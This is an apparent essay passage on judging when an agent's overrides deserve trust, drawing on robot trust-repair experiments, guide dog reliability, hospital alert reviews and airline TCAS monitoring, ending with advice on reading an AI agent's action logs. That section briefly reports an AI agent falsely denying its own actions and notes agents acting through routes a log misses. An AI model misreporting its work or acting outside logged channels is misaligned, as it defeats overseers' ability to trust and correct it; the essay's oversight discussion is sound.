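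Robots can win back trust by talking. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), Robinette, Howard and Wagner had 319 people follow a robot in a simulated office evacuation after it had guided them badly. An apology or a promise to do better failed to restore trust when it came straight after the mistake, but worked when the robot waited until it next asked people to follow it. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises from a robot co-worker that kept making mistakes. None fully restored people's view of its trustworthiness, and denials did worst.

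These experiments test ways to regain trust, but an agent can regain trust without deserving it, since an apology doesn't change its error rate. The first experiment is a little worrying because the words worked best when people had the least time to examine them. The second is more reassuring because repeated failures outweighed whatever the robot said.

A better reason to restore trust is evidence that someone has found and fixed the cause. If a guide robot stopped for a reflection and its maker has since changed the camera, the principal can test it at the same shop window at the same time of day. If nobody knows the cause, the mistake should stay in the record at full weight. A mistake that exposes a fault that will recur can deserve more weight than the formula gives it. For example, a robot that stops needlessly at one reflection may do the same at every window on the street.

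### When an old record expires

An agent's record is evidence about the agent that produced it. A software update can in effect create a new agent by changing the sensors' settings, the rule for intervening or the model that applies it. The log should therefore include the version number, the settings and any repairs. Removing Llama 2's system prompt, for example, greatly changed its refusals. Mechanics had fitted the miscalibrated sensor on the Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash, so flights before the repair were no guide to how MCAS would behave.

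The principal or the maker can test the new version by replaying the situations in the old log and comparing the new decisions with the old ones. If they all match, the update has probably not changed the rule, at least for situations like those in the log. Any differences show where to look for improvements or new faults.

When an update seems minor but nobody can replay the log, the principal can give the old record less weight. For example, counting each old override as half turns 18 out of 20 into 9 out of 10, though the choice of one half is a judgement. The estimate only falls from 86 to 83 per cent, but its range widens to between 59 and 98 per cent, and new overrides will change the estimate faster. If the model is completely replaced, the old record should get close to zero weight.

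An animal's reliability can change without anything like a software update. Rooney and colleagues found that dogs with more years since accreditation caught fewer lows and gave a larger share of false alerts, although they caught more highs. The odds of catching a low were 60 per cent lower for each extra year. For a dog that catches 83 per cent of lows, that would mean catching about 66 per cent a year later. The study compared different dogs rather than following the same ones over time, so some of the difference may reflect how the charity trained its earlier dogs. Wilson and colleagues saw a similar decline. Medical Detection Dogs asks owners for about six weeks of records every year, which is a sensible precaution for any working animal. Illness, a bad fright or failing eyesight would be a reason to check sooner.

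A new dog has no record of its own, however well its predecessor worked. The results of other dogs from the same school provide a starting estimate. The handler's log from the previous dog is also of some use, because it shows roughly how often the handler's own commands were unsafe, at which junctions, and in what weather.

The reverse happens when the principal moves and the agent stays the same. A handler who leaves a busy city for a quiet village will give fewer unsafe commands, so the dog's precision will fall even if its judgement has not changed. Unless the handler recalculates the precision for the village, they may mistake a run of needless refusals for a decline in the dog's judgement.

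## Having others review the overrides

A principal's log covers one agent working with one person. A reviewer with recordings, comparable cases and records from many users can find faults that no single log would reveal. Hospitals have studied this most thoroughly, using the software that checks doctors' prescriptions. When a doctor orders a drug that conflicts with something in the patient's record, the software usually shows an alert, which the doctor can dismiss. Occasionally it blocks the order. An alert is only a warning, while a block is an override, but reviewers can judge both in the same way. (Medical papers use "override" for a doctor's dismissal of an alert, so "dismissal" is the clearer word.)

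### What a reviewer can see

A principal is unlikely to notice when an agent stops intervening. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes an alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital that reminded doctors to test two-year-olds for lead. It failed for 850 days, and the researchers estimate that about 177,000 alerts never appeared, often several for the same child. The alerts for children of other ages still worked, and a doctor who saw no alert could reasonably assume that the child had already been tested. But the gap was immediately obvious when the researchers plotted how often each of the system's 201 alerts appeared.

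Another alert, for patients taking the heart drug amiodarone, failed more gradually. The drug's internal code changed in 2009, but the alert still checked for the old one. It kept working for existing patients, so the number of alerts fell only slowly as those patients stopped taking the drug. A researcher discovered the fault by chance in 2013, when the alert failed to appear during a demonstration.

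Users are much quicker to report needless alerts. After one software upgrade, the same hospital's system recommended mammograms and smear tests for a healthy two-month-old boy, and many users complained immediately. A developer who relies on complaints will therefore hear mostly about wrong overrides, and may keep making the agent less cautious without learning what it misses.

Comparing users can also show that the cause lies outside the agent. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined about 1,500 kinds of alert at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Eleven kinds produced nearly half of all dismissals. One of them warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection, and its dismissals rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site. Technical staff found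 no error in the alert or recent change to it. The clinic had ended universal masking for COVID-19 around that time, which probably contributed, but a nurse on one ward would have seen only a run of needless alerts.

### How to carry out a review

The reviewer should sample commands that the agent obeyed as well as its overrides. Suppose an agent has made 1,000 overrides and obeyed 99,000 commands, and the reviewer checks 100 of each at random. If 60 of the overrides were justified and one of the obeyed commands was dangerous, the agent made about 600 justified overrides and obeyed about 990 dangerous commands. It therefore caught only about 38 per cent of the dangerous commands, although about 99 per cent of the commands it obeyed were safe.

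That estimate is very rough because it depends on a single missed danger. The true number of misses could plausibly be from about 25 to 5,400. The reviewer can narrow the range by checking more of the obeyed commands, especially those more likely to be dangerous, such as commands that a user cancelled soon afterwards. The reviewer then has to give these cases less weight in the total, or the agent will appear to miss more dangers than it does.

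Reviewers should first see only what the agent and principal could have known at the time. For a guide dog's refusal, they could watch footage of the road up to the moment of the command, with the dog out of view, and write down whether stepping out looked dangerous. This shows whether caution was reasonable. They could then watch what the traffic did next and judge whether the override was justified. Recording the two verdicts separately keeps reviewers from mistaking a lucky refusal for good judgement.

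Two people should judge each case independently, using criteria they agreed on beforehand. Counting how often they agree can be misleading. Two judges who each consider 93 per cent of alerts irrelevant will agree 87 per cent of the time even if they choose at random. Researchers therefore use kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect. A low kappa suggests that the criteria are vague or the cases are hard to judge, and having a third judge settle the disagreements will not remove that uncertainty.

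The final report should include the agent's precision and the share of dangers it missed, each with a range, and the number of cases the judges could not decide.

### A block that changed prescriptions and delayed treatment

In 2010 Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published a randomized trial of a nearly unavoidable block on giving patients both warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Together the drugs make bleeding much more likely. According to Penn Medicine, Strom considered this one of the very few drug interactions known to matter, so it was a good candidate for a forceful override.

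The software blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the block or the usual procedure, which relied on a pharmacist. They counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Responses were successful after 57.2 per cent of 194 alerts with the block and 13.5 per cent of 148 without it.

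A trial like this partly solves the problem of the unseen outcome. Nobody can know what a particular doctor would have done without the block, but the control group shows what similar doctors usually do. At the control group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have succeeded anyway, so the block changed the result in about 85 cases.

After six months the university's ethics board stopped the trial. Four patients in the block group had not promptly received a drug they needed, which was warfarin for two and the antibiotic for the other two. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the block "actually hurt people".

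The trial's main result does not show whether the block did more good than harm, because it measures changed orders and not bleeds. Assuming that the researchers found every dangerous delay and that a delay is as bad as a bleed, the block was worthwhile only if it prevented more than four bleeds, or about one for every 21 orders it changed.

The ethics board had originally rejected the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that denying it to a control group would be unethical. Without the trial, the hospitals might have introduced the block for everyone, and each doctor who encountered a delay would have seen only one unlucky patient.

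### Judging the doctors

Most expert panels have asked whether doctors were right to dismiss an alert. In 2016 and 2017, two pharmacists at Brigham and Women's Hospital independently reviewed 2,448 dismissals in intensive care, using written criteria for each kind of alert. Their agreement was very high (kappa 0.89), and they judged that doctors had been right 81.6 per cent of the time.

Other reviewers, who did not know the pharmacists' verdicts, checked the charts for signs that the drug had harmed the patient. Possible or definite harm was about six times as common after dismissals the pharmacists had judged wrong as after those they had judged right. This suggests that the verdicts had some validity, but the two judgements were not fully independent. Many of the alerts concerned drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. The pharmacists considered the patient's earlier heart reading,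 and the other reviewers counted it as harm if the reading later passed a fixed limit. If a patient started near that limit, the pharmacists were more likely to judge the dismissal wrong and the other reviewers were more likely to record harm. The drug was also only a possible cause of nearly all the harms.

Reviewers' judgments of overrides vary greatly with the kind of alert. In a three-year study of a 793-bed teaching hospital, reviewers judged 98 per cent of overrides appropriate for alerts about duplicate drugs, but only 2.2 per cent for those suggesting a substitute because of the patient's kidney function. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that 29.4 per cent of overrides were appropriate for alerts about drugs and kidney function.

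The result of a review also depends on which doctors are sampled. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found that 68.2 per cent of 496 dismissals were appropriate, but the sample consisted of eight dismissals from each of the 62 clinicians who dismissed alerts most often, so the figure may not apply to their colleagues.

These figures don't measure the software's precision, because the panels reviewed only the alerts that doctors dismissed. Suppose doctors dismiss 90 of 100 alerts, and a panel finds that 72 of the 90 were needless and 18 were justified. Anywhere from none to all of the ten accepted alerts could have been justified, so the software's precision is between 18 and 28 per cent. A doctor can also be right to dismiss a justified alert, for example when a patient needs a risky drug and the doctor then monitors the patient closely.

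### Judging the software

Reviewers can avoid this confusion by judging the alert and the doctor's response separately. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (2022), Park, Chae and colleagues did this for 382 alerts in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. They sampled 200 alerts that the computer log listed as dismissed and 182 listed as accepted. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse then reviewed the patients' records.

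| | Doctor's response was right | Doctor's response was wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert was relevant | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Alert was irrelevant | 340 | 8 | 6 |

The doctors responded correctly to 92.4 per cent of the alerts, mostly by ignoring irrelevant ones, but they responded wrongly to 15 of the 28 relevant alerts. A principal can therefore judge over 90 per cent of an agent's interventions correctly and still get most of the important ones wrong.

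Only 7.3 per cent of the alerts were relevant, but that is not the precision of the whole system, because Park and colleagues chose 20 kinds of alert that doctors often dismissed. The judges also disagreed a good deal (kappa was 0.47 for the relevance of the alerts and 0.28 for the doctors' responses), so another panel might have sorted many cases differently.

The log also undercounted how often doctors dismissed alerts. Many doctors deleted a prescription after an alert and then ordered the same thing again within 48 hours. Counting these cases as dismissals raised the total from 200 to 355. The alerts that the log listed as accepted were relevant 7.7 per cent of the time, compared with 7.0 per cent for the others. A principal's apparent agreement with an agent is therefore poor evidence that the agent was right.

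In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025), two pharmacists at a German university hospital reviewed 647 software alerts. They first decided whether each alert was medically correct, and then whether it mattered for that patient. For example, an alert might correctly warn that two blood-pressure drugs can together raise potassium to a dangerous level, but the pharmacists judged it irrelevant if the patient's potassium was normal.

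They found 535 of the alerts correct and 105 of those relevant, so only 16 per cent of all the alerts passed both steps. The distinction helps a developer decide what to fix. An incorrect alert needs a better rule, while a correct but irrelevant one usually needs more information about the patient. A guide robot's mistaken refusals would fall into the same two groups. The robot may have reported a car that was not there, or a real car that was safely parked.

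Bauer and colleagues also looked for problems that the software had missed. After reviewing patients' medication, the pharmacists intervened 244 times, including 158 times when no alert had prompted them. The software's rules did not cover many of these problems, such as a patient needing a drug that nobody had prescribed. Although any missed problem leaves the principal exposed, a reviewer should count such cases separately, because the agent is failing at its job only when it misses dangers it was supposed to catch.

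### How airlines review collision advisories

Airlines continuously review pilots' responses through flight-data monitoring. They download recordings from their aircraft after flights and use software to search them for unusual events, including TCAS advisories. IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022) recommends assessing every advisory instead of a sample, since there are few enough to assess them all.

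An analyst checks whether the crew reported the advisory and whether they responded quickly enough and at the right vertical speed. SKYbrary's *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* (2025) grades the response by the more lenient of the two methods EUROCONTROL used in its radar study. If the response was poor, a safety manager can review an animation of the flight with both pilots and arrange more training. If the pilots filed no report, their identity may be confidential, and typically only a "gatekeeper" may contact them.

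IATA and EUROCONTROL want these meetings to be for learning, not punishment. Pilots who expect punishment have a reason to keep quiet, and evidence can be lost when they do. In 2016 two aircraft near Sudbury, Ontario, came within 0.4 nautical miles of each other at the same altitude after one captain manoeuvred against an advisory. The pilots did not report their responses, so controllers did not realise how serious the event was. By the time investigators found out, the cockpit voice recorders had recorded over it.

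The reviews have led to changes in both TCAS and training. Monitoring showed that some pilots at first flew the opposite way to the advisory, and problems with the version of TCAS then in use led to a new one. Among other changes, the new version replaced the spoken command "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with the more specific "Level off, level off".

A review can also find that the principals are causing the unnecessary interventions. An increase in level-off advisories may mean that crews are approaching their assigned altitudes too fast. The guidance therefore recommends that pilots slow their climb or descent to 1,500 feet a minute or less over the last 1,000 feet. This reduces unnecessary advisories without making TCAS less sensitive to real threats.

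However, grading compliance does not show whether the advisory was needed, since a pilot who promptly obeys an unnecessary one still gets full marks. IATA also encourages airlines to classify advisories as genuine, nuisance or false. An airline's recording shows only its own aircraft's side of the encounter, so the analyst may also need radar data from air traffic control to see where the other aircraft was going.

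### Follow-up visits to guide dog teams

A guide dog's work isn't recorded the way a flight is, so a school has to send someone to watch the dog. The teams that Pietrowiak followed in Poland and Slovakia had check-ups 6 and 12 months after the handover. A visiting instructor, unlike the handler, can see the traffic, the dog's reaction and the handler's use of the harness all at once. The instructor may notice that the dog refuses whenever the handler leans forward, or that it has stopped pausing at low kerbs.

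A visit of a few hours will probably include few refusals and perhaps no real danger, so the instructor can use the handler's log to choose which junctions to visit. If the dog has refused repeatedly at one corner, the instructor can watch several crossings there and at a similar corner nearby.

The visit may also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. The dog may recognise its old trainer, and a handler who expects an assessment may follow the rules more carefully than usual. Footage from ordinary walks would avoid both problems. If one camera faced the traffic and another the dog, a second instructor could judge the traffic without seeing the dog's response. The school could then compare teams and find out whether dogs from the same training group make the same mistakes.

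### Reading an AI agent's logs

An AI agent that works on a computer can leave a far more complete record than a dog. An action log can show the instruction, the information the agent received, each command it ran, any files it changed and the time of each step. A reviewer can use the log to tell whether the agent did what it was told, and whether a warning appeared before or after it refused. If the system also saved a copy of the files, the reviewer can try the refused instruction on that copy.

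The log is much weaker evidence of why the agent acted. If an agent read a security warning and then refused to install a program, either the warning or something else it had read may have caused the refusal. As with any stated reason, the reviewer can test this by removing the warning and running the agent again, preferably several times because its behaviour may vary.

A reviewer should check the agent's account of an override against the log, because the account can be wrong about what the agent did as well as why. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had falsely denied what it had done. The system that carries out the commands should write the log, so that the agent cannot edit it.

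Even an independent log can have gaps. When Wright and colleagues investigated the lead-test alert, they found that the staff's own list of changes contained no edits to it since 2006. An automatic log showed that someone had changed the rule, but a software fault had scrambled the details. They found the cause by comparing old backup tapes. Someone had added conditions about the patient's sex and smoking status, apparently by accident, and these prevented the alert from ever appearing.

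Comparing two records can reveal such gaps. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* compared data on 65 dismissed alerts with the patients' charts. The two matched in only 88 per cent of cases because some of the alerts were missing from the charts. With an AI agent, a reviewer could compare the action log with the records of the websites, databases and other programs it used. An action that appears only in those records would show that the agent could act through a route the log did not cover.

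### What can distort a review

People who know how an event ended tend to think it was more predictable than it was. This hindsight bias can work in the agent's favour or against it. If a handler insisted on crossing and a car hit the team, a reviewer may decide that the dog's refusal was obviously right, even if the dog had stopped for a smell. If the handler yielded and no car came, the same reviewer may call a sensible refusal needless. Hiding the outcome helps only if the rest of the file does not give it away. If a hospital chart ends in an emergency transfer, for instance, reviewers can tell that something went wrong.

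Reviewers may also have an interest in the result. An employee of the agent's maker may know the system best, but has a reason to excuse its mistakes or classify them as misuse. The two pharmacists in Bauer and colleagues' study concluded that hospitals still need pharmacists to interpret the alerts. They may well be right, but they were judging software that does part of their own work. The study also did not measure how often the two agreed.

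The maker's experts can still explain how the agent works, as long as someone else chooses the sample of overrides and makes the final judgement. The reviewer's pay should not depend on the verdict, and the maker should not be able to suppress it. The ethics board that stopped Strom's trial belonged to the researchers' own university, but it had the power to end their experiment.

Rare events are harder to review, because even an honest and careful reviewer may have too few cases. EUROCONTROL's year of radar data contained too few close encounters after a poor response to support statistically reliable conclusions. Airlines can pool their records to get more cases. IATA's shared database, which conceals the airlines' identities, held 2,434 advisories from January 2017 to October 2021. But pooling works only if the cases are comparable. Combining records from several versions of an agent could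 hide a fault that exists in only one of them.

Reviewers may also tire of looking for rare mistakes. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a hospital where pharmacists reviewed doctors' dismissals of very severe alerts. The pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2 per cent of cases, although doctors accepted 79.2 per cent of those recommendations. Someone who finds nothing wrong in 30 cases out of 31 may start to skim. Adding a few cases with known answers would show whether reviewers are still paying attention.

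### What should happen after a review

The people responsible for the agent should decide before the review which results will make them act. Otherwise they can explain away each bad result as it arrives. Their main choices are to retune the agent, narrow its authority or withdraw it.

Retuning makes sense when the mistakes share a fixable cause. Bauer and colleagues found 25 medically incorrect kidney alerts, 22 of which concerned low-dose aspirin, so changing one rule could remove most of them. The researchers reported this and other recurring faults to the manufacturer. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* describes a trial of alerts about blood thinners in which staff quickly found and corrected two errors in design or operation. After any such change, the developer has to retest for missed dangers and needless interventions.

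If the agent detects real dangers but its mistakes are too harmful, it may need less authority. After the trial of the near-unavoidable block, the Pennsylvania hospitals used a system in which a pharmacist called any doctor who ordered both drugs. The pharmacist could learn why the doctor wanted the combination, which is sometimes appropriate, such as for some patients with HIV. Strom said in HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* that hospitals should use hard blocks "extremely judiciously", and gave the example of blocking isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, for a pregnant patient.

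Alerts with less authority also give less protection, and turning a block into a reminder may be almost the same as removing it. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9 per cent of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2 per cent and reminders only 1 per cent. The researchers recommend mandatory alerts for drugs that a patient must not take, warnings for doubtful doses and reminders for low-risk problems.

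It is right to withdraw an agent when it is doing serious harm and nobody can quickly correct or contain it. The ethics board stopped Strom's trial because of four delayed treatments, even though the block changed far more orders than the usual procedure did. Withdrawing an agent is more dangerous when people depend on it. A blind handler whose dog has become unsafe in traffic may need a sighted guide or a cane until a replacement is ready. The handler should also know immediately that the dog's willingness to cross no longer means the road is clear.
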